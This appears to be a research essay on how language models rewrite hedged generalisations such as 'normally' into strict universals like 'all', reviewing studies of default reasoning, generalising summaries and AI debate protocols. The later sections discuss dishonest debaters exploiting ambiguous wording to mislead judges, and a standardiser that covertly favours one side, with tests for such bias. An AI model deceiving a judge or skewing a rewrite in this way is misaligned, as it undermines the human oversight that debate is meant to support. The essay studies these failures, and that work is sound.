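Existing partial checks would sometimes catch a mistaken "all". A program can test whether a set of formulas is consistent and, if it is not, identify the ones responsible. If the text includes the facts about firm B, the program will find that the universal contradicts them. But it can't determine which of the three formulas to change, and a model that received this feedback might "correct" B's sales figures. If the analyst mentioned only the 34 successes, the program would find no contradiction.

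Another method translates the formula into English and back, then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. This helps catch careless errors, but a model that consistently encodes "price rises reduce sales" as a universal would pass, because it would encode it the same way both times.

Human reviewers can do better, but they also miss errors. Experts in first-order logic had reviewed FOLIO's formulas, and a prover had checked that the formulas were grammatical and gave the expected labels, yet the audit still found all those errors. The two auditors initially disagreed on whether the formula was correct for 9.1% of the FOLIO items, and on whether the text was ambiguous for 10.2%. They settled these cases by discussion.

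Reviewers of large collections don't have time to check every item, so Brunello and colleagues propose that a model should sort the items first. People would start with those the model marked "?", then review those marked "no", and leave those marked "yes" until last, if they reviewed them at all. With the best model, this brought FOLIO to 90% accuracy after people had reviewed about a fifth of it, compared with about three quarters if they reviewed items in random order. This greatly reduces the work of finding ordinary errors, but a universal that the model accepts as the best available approximation would be reviewed last, if at all. The accuracy figures would not show this problem, because the reference formulas also use the universal reading for general rules.

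GroundWork gives the user much more control. A language model first extracts claims, grounds, warrants and the other Toulmin parts from the user's documents. The user then builds an argument in a separate workspace. The model can propose edits there, such as a new warrant, but they take effect only when the user accepts them through an operation called PROMOTE. Each extracted part links to its source passage, so the user can compare the two.

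This safeguard covers what enters the workspace. By then, a language model has already made a second pass during extraction, marking warrants as confirmed, modified or rejected and adjusting the strength of qualifiers. If it changes "in some cases" to "usually", the user starts from the stronger version. Users can't edit the extracted record, but they can write their own version in the workspace and mark the model's version as questioned.

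Vink and colleagues describe a medical scenario in which the layout helps a researcher notice an excessive generalisation. The researcher wants to know whether a redesigned cancer drug benefits patients. The system finds 16 items in favour and 4 against, but 12 of the 16 come from studies of mice. The step from mice to patients appears as a separate warrant, which the system marks as inferred because none of the six papers states it. The researcher then limits the claim to mice. The scenario is the designers' own illustration, so it shows what the system makes possible but not how often real users would do the same.

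They also interviewed four professionals, recruited through their own contacts: a data analyst, a business executive, a lawyer and an immunologist. Each spent about an hour discussing their work and watching a demonstration. The executive described checking AI summaries selectively, especially on familiar subjects. The lawyer emphasised which court a ruling came from and how recent it was, and the immunologist always went back to the original paper. These sensible habits mostly concern whether a source is reliable and whether the summary matches it. The immunologist came closest to the question of exceptions, remarking that much in the field depends on context. The study did not test whether participants would detect a changed hedge or any other error.

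A reviewer who compares line 1 with the source has a fair chance of noticing that "other things being equal" is missing. The change is much harder to notice if the analyst said only "raising a product's price reduces its sales". The standardised version, "all price rises reduce sales", then leaves nothing out, and the added "all" may look like a harmless clarification. To object, the reviewer would have to think of a case like firm B and ask whether the analyst meant to exclude it.

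### Asking the analyst

The analyst could answer that question directly. Mensfelt and colleagues observe that many current systems translate a text in a single step, and suggest that future systems ask users about ambiguous terms and unstated assumptions. ABDA-NL already has its user confirm each formal statement, which helps if the user is making the argument and understands the notation.

The people who wrote the documents that a GroundWork user uploads are usually not there to ask, and a speaker may never have thought of an unstated premise. Even an available speaker may not have decided how many exceptions to allow, so asking may lead them to make a new decision rather than report what the sentence meant. In a debate, an analyst who is asked only after the opponent has brought up firm B also has an obvious reason to answer "normally".

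## What language models do with generalisations

A language model that standardises the price argument has to recognise that "other things being equal" allows exceptions, and then write a first line that also allows them. Working out whether firm A's sales will fall is a separate task, which a judge or a logic program can do from the finished list. Researchers have tested how well models reason with defaults, recognise them in ordinary text and write them down. Standardisation depends mostly on recognising and writing defaults, but many of the experiments measure reasoning, and a model may be good at one of these tasks and poor at another.

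### Reasoning with a default

Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked 28 models 20 questions on each of 20 patterns of default reasoning. One question was whether, given that adults have driving licences and Mary doesn't have one, we can "defeasibly infer" that Mary isn't an adult. Models had to answer "yes" or "no", and the researchers compared their answers with the judgements of experts in the literature. The researchers also wrote versions about invented kinds, such as "Zarpies live in the ocean", so that models could not rely on background knowledge, and the models gave much the same answers.

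The best models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave the expected answer 96.5% and 96.0% of the time on 15 patterns that the researchers regard as uncontroversial. Phi-2 and Llama 2 Chat 13B scored 80.1% and 79.9%, but a model that always answered "yes" would also score about 80%, because "yes" is the expected answer for 12 of the 15 patterns.

Some of the expected answers are also open to dispute. The expected answer to the question about Mary is "yes", which requires turning a default round. Prakken objects to that move, but the question counts as uncontroversial here.

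One of the patterns has the same form as the price argument. Dogs have tails, David and Chuck are dogs, and Chuck has no tail. Can we infer that David has one? David is in firm A's position and Chuck is in firm B's, so the expected answer is "yes". Across all 28 models, 59.2% of answers were right, compared with 80.5% in the simplest pattern, which leaves Chuck out. A single exception made the models much less accurate about a different dog, though most of the newer and larger ones still did well.

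Asking models to reason step by step before answering lowered accuracy by an average of 11.1 percentage points among those that had scored above 75%, though one version of GPT-4o gained 17 points. Yi Chat 34B and two Llama 2 models lost between 33 and 42 points each, and without those three the average fall would have been under 6 points.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken read three models' wrong answers and found that some explicitly treated exceptions as counterexamples. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for instance, was told that hummingbirds drink nectar but that one hummingbird, Frank, doesn't, and was asked whether another, Henry, does. It reasoned that Frank contradicted the general statement and answered "no", even though it conceded that Henry probably drinks nectar, which is all a provisional "yes" requires.

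The same misreading can also lead to a right answer. GPT-4 treated "Snerfs are happy" as implying that all snerfs are happy, and "Quandles are not happy" as implying that no quandle is. When asked whether snerfs who are quandles are happy, it found a contradiction and answered "no", which was the expected answer.

In 2025, Emily Allaway and Kathleen McKeown used a second design, testing 12 models on five rules of default reasoning with a set of problems about generics and the properties that members of a kind inherit. Kirkpatrick and Sterken cover more rules and also compare generics with universals, which Allaway and McKeown do not.

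Some newer models make the opposite mistake and keep a conclusion after an exception has defeated it. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) generated 900 conversations about invented objects. The model received some default rules, then one new fact at a time, and after each fact it was asked whether a conclusion still held. In the conversations about default rules, when GPT-5.1 had just answered "yes" and the next fact defeated the conclusion, it correctly changed its answer only 3.5% of the time.

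GPT-5-mini did so in 20.3% of cases, although in 95.4% of the same cases it correctly said, in answer to a follow-up question, that the new fact weakened the conclusion. In the price example, this is like agreeing that the forecast for firm A is weaker because its customers can't do without its product, and then repeating the forecast unchanged.

These conversations also contained irrelevant facts and sources of unequal reliability, so not every error was about defaults. Some models did much better. Gemma 4 31B was only 9 points less accurate when a fact defeated its conclusion than when a fact supported it. The difference for Qwen3-32B was 67 points in its ordinary mode and about 1 point in its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. By contrast, step-by-step prompting made older models perform worse, but the models and tasks were different. GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning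 model, so reasoning before answering does not guarantee good results.

### Recognising a generic

A model could pass all these tests and still read "birds fly" as "all birds fly" when it has to rewrite the sentence. Kirkpatrick and Sterken looked for this by asking the questions for eight of their patterns in three matched wordings:

- From "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat", can we defeasibly infer that Chuck is cute? The expected answer is "yes".
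- From the same premises, does it deductively follow that Chuck is cute? The expected answer is "no", because Chuck may be an exception.
- From "All cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat", does it deductively follow that Chuck is cute? The expected answer is "yes".

On this simplest pattern, models answered the first wording correctly 80.5% of the time, the second 25.1% and the third 74.8%. So when asked what follows deductively, they said "yes" about three quarters of the time whether or not the premise contained "all". Kirkpatrick and Sterken conclude that most models either fail to distinguish defeasible from deductive inference or treat generics as universals.

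Another possible explanation, which they also raise, is that some models say "yes" more readily than others, whatever the question. Such models would gain marks where "yes" is right and lose them where it is wrong. This would explain why models that did better on the first wording did worse on the second (a correlation of −0.68). It would also explain the strong positive correlation (0.90) in the one pattern where "no" is right for both wordings.

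However, a tendency to say "yes" regardless of the premises cannot fully explain the results. The published scores also include how often models said "yes" when the premises contained an exception.

| Premises about dogs (the question is whether David has a tail) | Generic, "defeasibly infer" | Generic, "deductively follow" | "All", "deductively follow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have tails. David is a dog. | 80.5% | 74.9% | 74.8% |
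| The same, and Chuck is a dog without a tail. | 59.2% | 38.8% | 29.9% |
| Dogs have tails. David is a dog without a tail. | 13.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

Models nearly always said "no" when the premises already denied the conclusion. Chuck also weakened the inference least for the generic with "defeasibly infer" and most for the sentence with "all", which is the right order. Models that read every generic as a universal and ignored the difference between "defeasibly" and "deductively" would have given the same answers to all three wordings. Many of the tested models probably accepted any conclusion that looked plausible and paid too little attention to the word "deductively", which is a milder fault than turning generics into universals.

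The low figures under "all" in the last two rows are also only a minor fault. Kirkpatrick and Sterken count "yes" as correct there because "all dogs have tails" entails that David has one. But the premises contradict each other, so not answering "yes" is reasonable if the model detected the contradiction.

The percentages also depend on the phrasing. For the pattern with Chuck, replacing "defeasibly infer" with "defeasibly conclude" made almost no difference. Putting the premises into a single "if" sentence and asking whether the conclusion was "reasonable" gave results uncorrelated with the original ones.

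The questions about Chuck and David resemble Question 1, since they are about what to expect of a new case. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024), in *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, earlier tested something closer to Question 2. They took generics that a model had accepted as true, such as "Birds fly", gave it an exception, such as "Penguins don't fly", and asked again whether the generic was true. All seven models, which were medium-sized and open, then accepted fewer generics. Four of them rejected every abstract sentence of the form "Birds have property P".

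Agreement also fell when the new sentence supported the generic ("Owls fly") or had nothing to do with it, so the drop after an exception doesn't clearly show that the models treat exceptions as counterexamples. After a supporting example, Mixtral accepted fewer than 10% of the abstract generics. Perhaps some models took the repeated question as a hint that their first answer had been wrong. OpenHermes provides stronger evidence, because it still accepted more than 85% of the abstract generics after a supporting or irrelevant example. For some of them, such as "Birds have property P", only an exception changed its answer. But that change may be reasonable, since anyone who knows nothing about property P except that eagles lack it has some reason to doubt that birds in general have it.

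The models in both studies date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of three wordings on 2026 models. The closest recent evidence comes from *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a study of how twelve models judge whether a generic is acceptable. Two of the twelve, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash, are from 2026.

They started from an experiment in which people had rated generics from −3 (definitely reject) to +3 (definitely accept). For generics that describe a feature, such as "ducks lay eggs", this formula fitted the ratings best:

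*A* = −1.81 + 0.04*P* + 1.16*C* − 0.01*PC*

*A* is the acceptability of the generic. *P* is people's estimate of the percentage chance that a member of the kind has the feature. *C* runs from −3 to +3 and measures how strongly the feature points to that kind rather than to similar ones. If *C* is 0, *A* is positive only when *P* is above about 45. If *C* is 2, *A* is positive even when *P* is close to zero, which is why people accept "mosquitoes carry malaria". Nobody has fitted the formula to sentences about prices, but with *P* at 85 and *C* at 0 it gives an *A* of 1.6, which is fairly comfortably positive.

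The models' ratings followed the same pattern, though less clearly. As with people, statements about a rare feature were rated higher when the feature pointed strongly to its kind. Most of the larger models also rejected "Canadians are right-handed", as people do. If the models treated generics as universals, a rare feature's distinctiveness should not raise the rating, so its effect is moderately good evidence against that reading. However, by far the best predictor of a model's rating was whether the model judged the statement to be factually true.

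Abassy and colleagues also put "All", "Most" and "Some" in front of each generic and recorded which word made the rest of the sentence most probable for six of the smaller models. "All" fitted best for the most common features and "Some" for the rarest. This comes close to measuring how a model would word line 1, and the result is slightly worrying because a very common feature may not be universal. But these models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers measured probabilities and didn't ask the models to rewrite anything.

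### Summaries that broaden a finding

Language models often broaden a claim when they paraphrase it. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. The models summarised 200 abstracts from leading scientific and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as generalised if it was a generic, was in the present tense, or recommended an action. They then compared how many originals and how many summaries contained such a conclusion.

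Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion, but 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them did, an increase of 45 percentage points. For ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B, the increase ranged from 26 to 73 points, depending on the model and the prompt. Summaries by three of the systems were also broader than those written by experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, with nearly five times the odds of a generalised conclusion. Summaries by the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals.

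One original text reported that weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. It also specified most of the patients' other treatments. LLaMA's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. A doctor who read only the summary would not learn how long the trial lasted or that the drug was compared with a placebo.

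Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds by 76%. A developer who wants a faithful standardiser would therefore do better to test a prompt's effect than to infer it from the wording.

This way of counting is strict, since changing "was" to "is" can be enough to make a claim count as broader. Many of the broader claims also contained hedges such as "may" or "suggests", and Peters and Chin-Yee did not ask whether the broader claims were true. But the most frequent change was from a quantified claim to a generic, which is important here. GPT-4 Turbo, given the simplest prompt, made a conclusion generic in 51 of 200 summaries and did the reverse in 17. Claude 2 did so in 13 and 12, so the drift towards generics is not inevitable.

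This shows how the evidence for a default can be lost before the argument is standardised, though not that models write "all". If a model first condenses the analyst's report, it may turn "sales fell after 34 of 40 price rises" into "price rises reduce sales". A standardiser who works from the summary, or a reviewer who checks line 1 against it, will then not see the best evidence that the analyst was allowing for exceptions.

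Abassy and colleagues report that, in later work (2026), Peters and other colleagues found that models rate scientific generics as more generalisable and more credible than people do. This finding is related to the experiment with summaries but does not replicate it, since it concerns how models interpret generics.

### Writing defaults in a formal language

If models lose exceptions partly because the target language has no place for them, a language with default rules ought to help. Law is a natural test because legal rules have many recognised exceptions. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, had models translate part of Australia's consumer protection code for telecommunications companies into defeasible deontic logic. This logic consists of default rules, whose conclusions can be obligations, prohibitions or permissions, and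 a ranking that settles conflicts between rules.

The researchers had eight models from OpenAI and DeepSeek write rules for 22 short passages on handling complaints, giving them step-by-step instructions and three worked examples. Experts had written 52 rules for the same passages. A model's rule counted as a full match if both its conditions and its conclusion meant the same as those in an expert's rule. OpenAI's o3 wrote 57 rules, of which 36 matched, or 63% of its own rules and 69% of the experts'. A version of GPT-4o with extra training on 44 other passages from the code also matched 36 rules but wrote only 45, so 80% of its rules matched. In the comparison with the experts' rules, the models never confused an obligation with a permission or a prohibition.

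These scores probably understate the models' ability. Some of their extra rules had good support in the text but counted as errors because the experts had not written them. Experts also disagree. In an earlier experiment, three experienced coders translated parts of the Australian Copyright Act, and even after agreeing on a vocabulary, only 26% to 53% of their rules corresponded in meaning.

The errors are more informative than the scores. Under one clause, a company may close a complaint only if the consumer consents or the company has followed certain other clauses. In one translation, the model wrote four rules for when closing is permitted but left out the general rule that complaints must stay open. The equivalent in the price example would be to list luxury goods and necessities as exceptions but leave out the rule that price rises normally reduce sales.

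Another translation did include the general rule, but wrote every exception into its conditions. It forbids closing the complaint if the consumer has not consented and the company has not followed any of several clauses. Horner and colleagues point out that "there is a complaint" would have been a sufficient condition. The longer version applies only once somebody has established that every exception is absent, so it does not forbid closing the complaint if nobody knows whether the consumer consented. The model used the notation of default rules but wrote something closer to a strict rule with listed exceptions.

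Models also named things inconsistently. For a complaint that can be resolved within 15 days, the experts always used one term, while models switched between several, such as "resolveIn15Days" and "resolvedBy15Days". A logic program treats different terms like these as unrelated, so an exception for "necessities" would fail to block a price rule if the facts described firm A's product as "essential".

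All the rules in this study were defeasible, so the models never had to choose between a strict rule and a default. The researchers also left out the ranking between rules, because it rarely mattered in these passages. The study therefore shows that models from 2024 and 2025 could write usable default rules when someone else had already decided to use defaults.

More recent models have attempted a harder version of the same task. Batzoglou (2026), in *ABD*, gave eleven models a default already written in first-order logic, with an abnormality predicate like McCarthy's, and several small invented worlds containing objects that violated it. The model had to write a single definition of "abnormal" that made the default consistent with every world and applied to as few objects as possible. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 98.8% of the 600 problems, but only 62.2% of its definitions still worked on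 new worlds of the same kind.

GPT-5.4 counted the fewest objects as abnormal, but its definitions were on average more than four times as long as Opus 4.6's, and the share that worked fell from 85.2% to 24.8% on new worlds. Many of them seem to have picked out the particular objects the model was shown without capturing what those objects had in common. Someone could likewise cover the six contrary price rises by defining "abnormal" as "sells umbrellas in Leeds, or watches in Geneva, or …". That definition would fit the records perfectly but would not help decide whether firm A is abnormal. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote much shorter definitions, and 82.2% of them worked on the new worlds.

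### The experiment that is missing

No published study seems to have given models arguments containing hedged generalisations, asked for a standard form, and counted how often the first line used "all" and how often "normally". The closest observation is a single example from Ryu and colleagues, in which "this medicine" became "all medicines".

Such an experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could take a few hundred arguments, vary whether the speaker says "all", "usually", "other things being equal" or nothing, and ask people what each speaker meant. They could then compare models' first lines with those judgements, once when the models can choose any wording and once when every step must be deductively valid. If asked, a strong 2026 model would very likely explain correctly that "other things being equal" allows for exceptions. But GPT-5-mini failed to act on weaknesses it had identified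 itself, which is a reason not to assume that a model that can explain the exceptions would also preserve them when it rewrites the argument.

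## How the choice changes what a judge decides

A judge who receives the price argument in standard form has to decide which debater must address firm B. Lawyers call this the burden of proof. The wording of line 1 largely determines which side carries the burden, and that side loses the point if it remains unsettled.

### Who has to answer firm B

If line 1 is "All price rises reduce sales", one sound contrary case refutes it, so the analyst has to discredit all six. For B, the analyst has to show that it never raised its price or that its sales did fall, because explaining why B kept its sales would not save line 1. Otherwise, the analyst has to withdraw line 1 and defend a narrower claim. Even with a 90% chance of discrediting each case, independently of the others, the analyst would have only a 53% chance of discrediting all six.

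If line 1 is "Normally, price rises reduce sales", the analyst still has to support it, and can cite the 34 cases out of 40. The opponent then has to show that A is an exception, not just that exceptions exist, since "normally" allows for them.

The burden matters most when evidence is scarce. If neither debater can find out whether A's customers could do without its product, the analyst wins under "normally" but loses under "All price rises reduce sales, except on necessities".

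### The same evidence, two winners

Suppose two debaters argue about Question 1. Both know the 40 records and know that B's main rival closed in the month B raised its price. Nobody knows anything unusual about A. As in recursive debate, the opponent chooses a line to challenge, and the judge rules only on that challenge.

| Turn | If line 1 begins with "All" | If line 1 begins with "Normally" |
|---|---|---|
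| The analyst opens | The analyst presents the three lines and cites the 34 falls in sales. | The same. |
| The opponent challenges | The opponent attacks line 1 and cites firm B. | The same. |
| The analyst replies | The analyst explains that B's main rival had closed. | The same. |
| The opponent responds | The opponent points out that "all" includes firms whose rivals close. | The opponent has to argue that A is like B, but has no evidence that A's rival is closing. |
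| The judge rules | Line 1 is false, so the opponent wins. | B is an exception and nobody has shown that A is one, so the analyst wins. |

Both rulings are correct for the wording the judge received. With the "all" wording, Question 1 remains open, but a debate judge usually has to name a winner.

Suppose the same debate were held about each of 100 firms like those in the records, and 85 of them went on to lose sales. A judge who always ruled for the analyst would be right 85 times, and one who always ruled for the opponent only 15 times. With "all" on the sheet, a judge could therefore follow the rules perfectly and do much worse than a coin toss.

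"Normally" carries a different risk, because a judge who accepts every contrary case as an exception will uphold even a bad generalisation. The analyst should have to show that the default is a good one before the opponent has to show that A is exceptional.

### Strict for one side only

In most debates, each side relies on its own generalisation. Suppose A's main rival is closing, and the opponent argues that firms whose main rivals close keep their sales. In the opponent's records of 20 such closures, the remaining firm kept its sales after 17 but not after the other 3, one of which involved firm C. Both generalisations therefore held in 85% of recorded cases, and each has known exceptions.

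| Analyst's line about price rises | Opponent's line about closing rivals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "All" | "All" | Neither argument survives. B refutes one line and C refutes the other. |
| "Normally" | "Normally" | Both arguments survive, and the judge needs a reason to prefer one. |
| "All" | "Normally" | The opponent wins. B refutes the analyst's line, while C is only an exception. |
| "Normally" | "All" | The analyst wins. C refutes the opponent's line, while B is only an exception. |

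When both lines are strict or both are defeasible, the judge can see that the dispute is unresolved. The useful question is then what happens to firms that raise their prices just as a rival closes. When only one line is strict, one argument has already failed, so the judge never reaches that question.

Each rewriting can look reasonable by itself. Economists speak of a "law of demand", so a reviewer might well accept "all price rises reduce sales". The sentence about closing rivals sounds more like a rule of thumb, so "normally" seems natural there. If both speakers used bare generics, a reviewer who checks each line against its source may approve both. The reviewer would notice the problem only by comparing the two lines and asking why equally good records led to different wordings.

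### Error, habit or favouritism

A single lopsided pair of lines does not show why the standardiser produced it. It may be a random error, in which case the standardiser will sometimes produce a different wording when it processes the same text again, and over many debates the stricter wording will hurt both sides about equally often.

The choice may also result from a uniform habit, such as writing "all" whenever the speaker used no hedge. The wording then stays the same from run to run and doesn't depend on which side uses the sentence. But the habit can still favour one side. If one debater has learned to put "usually" in every sentence and the other hasn't, only the second debater's generalisations will become universals.

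If the standardiser favours one side, it will word a generalisation strictly when that side uses it. Researchers could test this by giving the same sentence to each side in turn. "Raising a product's price reduces its sales" can support a case against A's price rise, because A will lose customers, or a case for it, because A will stop running out of stock. The project *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate* uses a similar swap to study judges. Its researchers move an advantage from one side to the other and check whether the winner changes.

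Suppose the standardiser's wording changes with the side in 20 such pairs, and in 15 of them the side researchers suspect it disfavours gets "all". A fair coin lands heads 15 or more times in 20 tosses only about 2% of the time, so chance would be a poor explanation. The researchers could also hide the conclusion and the debaters' names from the standardiser. If the difference then disappears, it depended on information about whose argument was being rewritten.

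Even this would not prove that the favouritism was deliberate, because a model might be stricter with arguments for conclusions it rates as implausible without aiming to change the verdict. Better evidence would be an instruction to help one side, or written reasoning in which the model chooses a wording because of who will win. Running the standardiser several times and taking the most common wording would reduce random error, but it would not remove a habit or a preference.

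### How people read generalisations

So far the judge has read "all" and "normally" exactly as a logician would. Experiments suggest that many people don't.

*Generic statements require little evidence for acceptance but have powerful implications* (Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman, 2010) reports an experiment that used sentences about invented animals, such as "Lorches have purple feathers". Some participants were given the sentence and estimated what percentage of lorches have purple feathers. Others were told the percentage, which was 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90, and judged whether the sentence was true. The estimates averaged about 95%, but the average percentage at which participants accepted such sentences was about 70%. When the sentences included "most", the two figures were about equal.

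The researchers calculated the 70% figure by averaging all the percentages at which each participant answered "true", so it is not a threshold. Somebody who accepted the sentence at 50, 70 and 90 would score 70. Many participants must therefore have accepted generics at percentages well below 70.

Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022), in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds*, repeated the experiment with 112 American adults and again found a very large difference, nearly two standard deviations. They added a 100% level because the original scoring had to assign a score to anyone who rejected every sentence. A further study with 213 adults found a similar gap for invented groups of people, even though other participants expected people within a group to vary more than animals of one kind.

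Psychologists disagree about the cause. According to Cella and colleagues, Robert van Rooij and Katrin Schulz think people confuse how typical a feature is of a kind with how common it is. Michael Henry Tessler and Noah Goodman think listeners assume a high percentage unless their background knowledge suggests a lower one. If Tessler and Goodman are right, a judge who knows something about pricing should be harder to mislead than one who knows nothing about lorches.

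If the pattern extends to prices, leaving both "all" and "normally" out of line 1 would help the analyst. A judge would readily accept the bare generic "raising a product's price reduces its sales" because it held in 34 of 40 cases, and might then expect nearly every price rise to reduce sales.

Readers may also trust a bare generic a little less. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), laypeople and scientists thought generic conclusions applied more widely than past-tense ones, but found them less credible. A judge might therefore find "sales fell after 34 of 40 price rises" more believable than "price rises reduce sales", but less informative about A.

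The number of exceptions has little effect on whether people accept familiar generics. *Generalizing About Striking Properties* cites an experiment in which people accepted sentences like "tigers have stripes" 96% of the time, those like "ducks lay eggs" 85%, and those like "sharks attack people" 77%, although perhaps 99% of sharks never attack anyone. Danger may explain some of this tolerance of exceptions, but in three experiments Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (*The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, 2024) found that its effect is probably smaller than earlier work suggested.

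### When "all" does not mean all

People can also be too lenient with "all", and often accept a sentence that contains it despite knowing of exceptions.

Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg (2011), in *Do all ducks lay eggs?*, asked adults to judge sentences such as "all ducks lay eggs". In a 2007 pilot study, participants had agreed with such sentences 46% of the time. In the first 2011 experiment, participants accepted "all" sentences about characteristic properties of a kind in more than half of trials. They often did so even when they had just said that male ducks don't lay eggs, and even when the researchers offered correct alternatives such as "some ducks do not lay eggs".

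Leslie and colleagues conclude that generics express the mind's default way of generalising, and that people sometimes use it even when they read "all". Memory errors seem to follow the same pattern, since adults often remember "all" sentences as generics. So a judge who reads a long list of premises and rules on it later might forget that line 1 contained "all".

*A New Look at the ‘Generic Overgeneralisation’ Effect* offers four other explanations, which may work together. Some participants may not know the facts about ducks. Some may take "all ducks" to mean all species of duck, or only the ducks that are relevant to egg-laying. And the word "all" has peculiarities that other quantifying words may not share. Leslie and colleagues had designed follow-up experiments to rule out ignorance and both alternative meanings of "all ducks", so the dispute is partly about how well those experiments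 worked.

Why a judge reads "all" loosely matters less to a debate than whether the judge does so. A judge who does may let the analyst keep line 1 despite firm B, which would undo some of the harm from a mistaken universal. But this is unreliable for two reasons. Leslie and colleagues expected the effect mainly for properties that stem from a thing's nature, like a duck's egg-laying, and nobody has tested it on prices. Also, nobody argued with the participants in those experiments, whereas a debate opponent will insist that "all" means every one.

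### How one extra condition can move the burden

People can also be too quick to abandon a default. In 1989, the psychologist Ruth Byrne published an experiment with sentences like "If she has an essay to write, she will study late in the library". When told that she had an essay to write, 96% of participants concluded that she would study late. When Byrne added "If the library stays open, she will study late in the library", only 38% drew that conclusion, although nobody had suggested that the library might close early. When Byrne instead added a second reason to study, such as having textbooks to read, the figure stayed at 96%.

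Byrne's result shows that people often treat an "if" sentence as defeasible even when its wording is strict. Guy Politzer and Martin Braine objected in 1991 that the extra sentence gives readers a reason to doubt the original one. If so, participants had stopped accepting the premises rather than rejecting a valid inference. The objection is fair as a point about human logic, but a judge would reach the same verdict in a debate on either account.

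In the price debate, the opponent could say "If A's customers can do without its product, its sales will fall" without offering any evidence about them. Under Reiter's default rule, the forecast stands until someone shows that the product is a necessity. If judges react as Byrne's participants did, many will withdraw the forecast as soon as they hear the extra condition. The analyst would then have to prove that A is normal, a burden the word "normally" was supposed to remove.

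The encoding assigns a burden of proof, but judges may shift it. They may be too lenient with statements that use "all", too confident after reading a bare generic, and too easily put off by a possible exception. It is hard to predict which tendency will prevail in a debate.

### Would a judge correct a wrong encoding?

Even a judge who notices that "other things being equal" has become "all" still has to trust their own reading over the output of a system that is usually right.

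Studies of how people check AI answers are not very reassuring. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which participants were told that a model was usually but not always right. In one, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. In the other, reading arguments for both possible answers made participants more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. The model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and participants were checking facts. Judging whether a paraphrase is faithful may be easier, since people can compare it with the original.

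*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with a single AI adviser for judges evaluating factual claims about COVID-19. In 140 sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the single adviser argued for the wrong one. Only 49% of these judges still had the right answer at the end. Overall accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser.

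A standardised argument resembles the single adviser in that the judge receives only one version of line 1, despite hearing two views about prices. If the debaters may not dispute the wording, nobody argues for a different reading.

If the two sides are allowed to dispute the standard form, the analyst has good reason to object to "all", and Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that hearing an objection would help. The opponent benefits from "all" and so has no reason to correct it. But "I never said *all*" sounds like an excuse just after firm B has been mentioned, and a judge who has seen only the standard form cannot check whether it is true.

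### Ambiguous wording and cross-examination

Sometimes a debater's excuse is just an evasion. The trials AISI cites, in which debaters won by using ambiguous language, took place at OpenAI, and Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano described them in 2020. People debated tricky physics problems before a non-expert judge.

The trick works with any claim that is true on one reading but supports the conclusion only on another, false reading. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside it, "the iceberg" could mean the ice and the air together or only the ice. The dishonest debater switched between these meanings depending on which step the honest debater attacked. The honest debater had too little space to reliably make the difference clear to the judge.

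A bare generic about prices allows the same trick. When the opponent mentions firm B, the analyst says the sentence only meant "usually". When the opponent asks why A couldn't be another exception, the analyst treats it as if it meant "always". Writing an explicit word such as "usually" or "always" on line 1 prevents this, but the analyst is then bound by that word even if it is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano proposed cross-examination as a remedy. A debater may question an earlier copy of the other debater, one that doesn't know which step has since come under attack. If the copy and the current debater answer differently, the questioner can show the judge both answers.

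In the price debate, the opponent could ask the analyst's earlier copy whether one firm that raised its price and kept its sales would refute line 1. If the copy answers yes, firm B refutes the line. If it answers no, the analyst has accepted that the line is a default and cannot later claim certainty about A. A clever analyst will expect somebody to mention B and will probably answer no, but must then keep to that reading for the rest of the debate. This is better than asking the analyst only after B has come up.

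Cross-examination works only if a debater wrote the generalisation, because it requires an earlier copy of the author, and none is available when the debaters are arguing about a published report. There is also little evidence that cross-examination helps. AISI notes that more recent debates with human participants have not used it and lists replicating its benefit as an open task, which is difficult because nobody can restore a person's mind to an earlier state.

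As a simpler precaution, Carro and colleagues required each AI debater in their experiments to follow one line of reasoning, consistent with a general position on the topic. They feared that models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same view and merely word it differently. A similar rule could stop the analyst from changing what line 1 means, but a standardiser would still have to choose which meaning to write down.

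### Is a change of strictness a small change?

Recent debate protocols include protection against results that depend on small errors, so it is worth checking whether that protection covers a change from "all" to "normally".

The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* has two AI debaters, Alice and Bob. Alice divides her claim into sub-claims and states whether each is true. A fixed rule, which the paper calls an aggregator, combines her answers into an overall answer. Bob can then object that the overall answer depends too heavily on a few sub-claims, and Alice loses if he is right. Otherwise he picks one sub-claim, and they debate that next. After a set number of rounds, a human judge rules on one small question.

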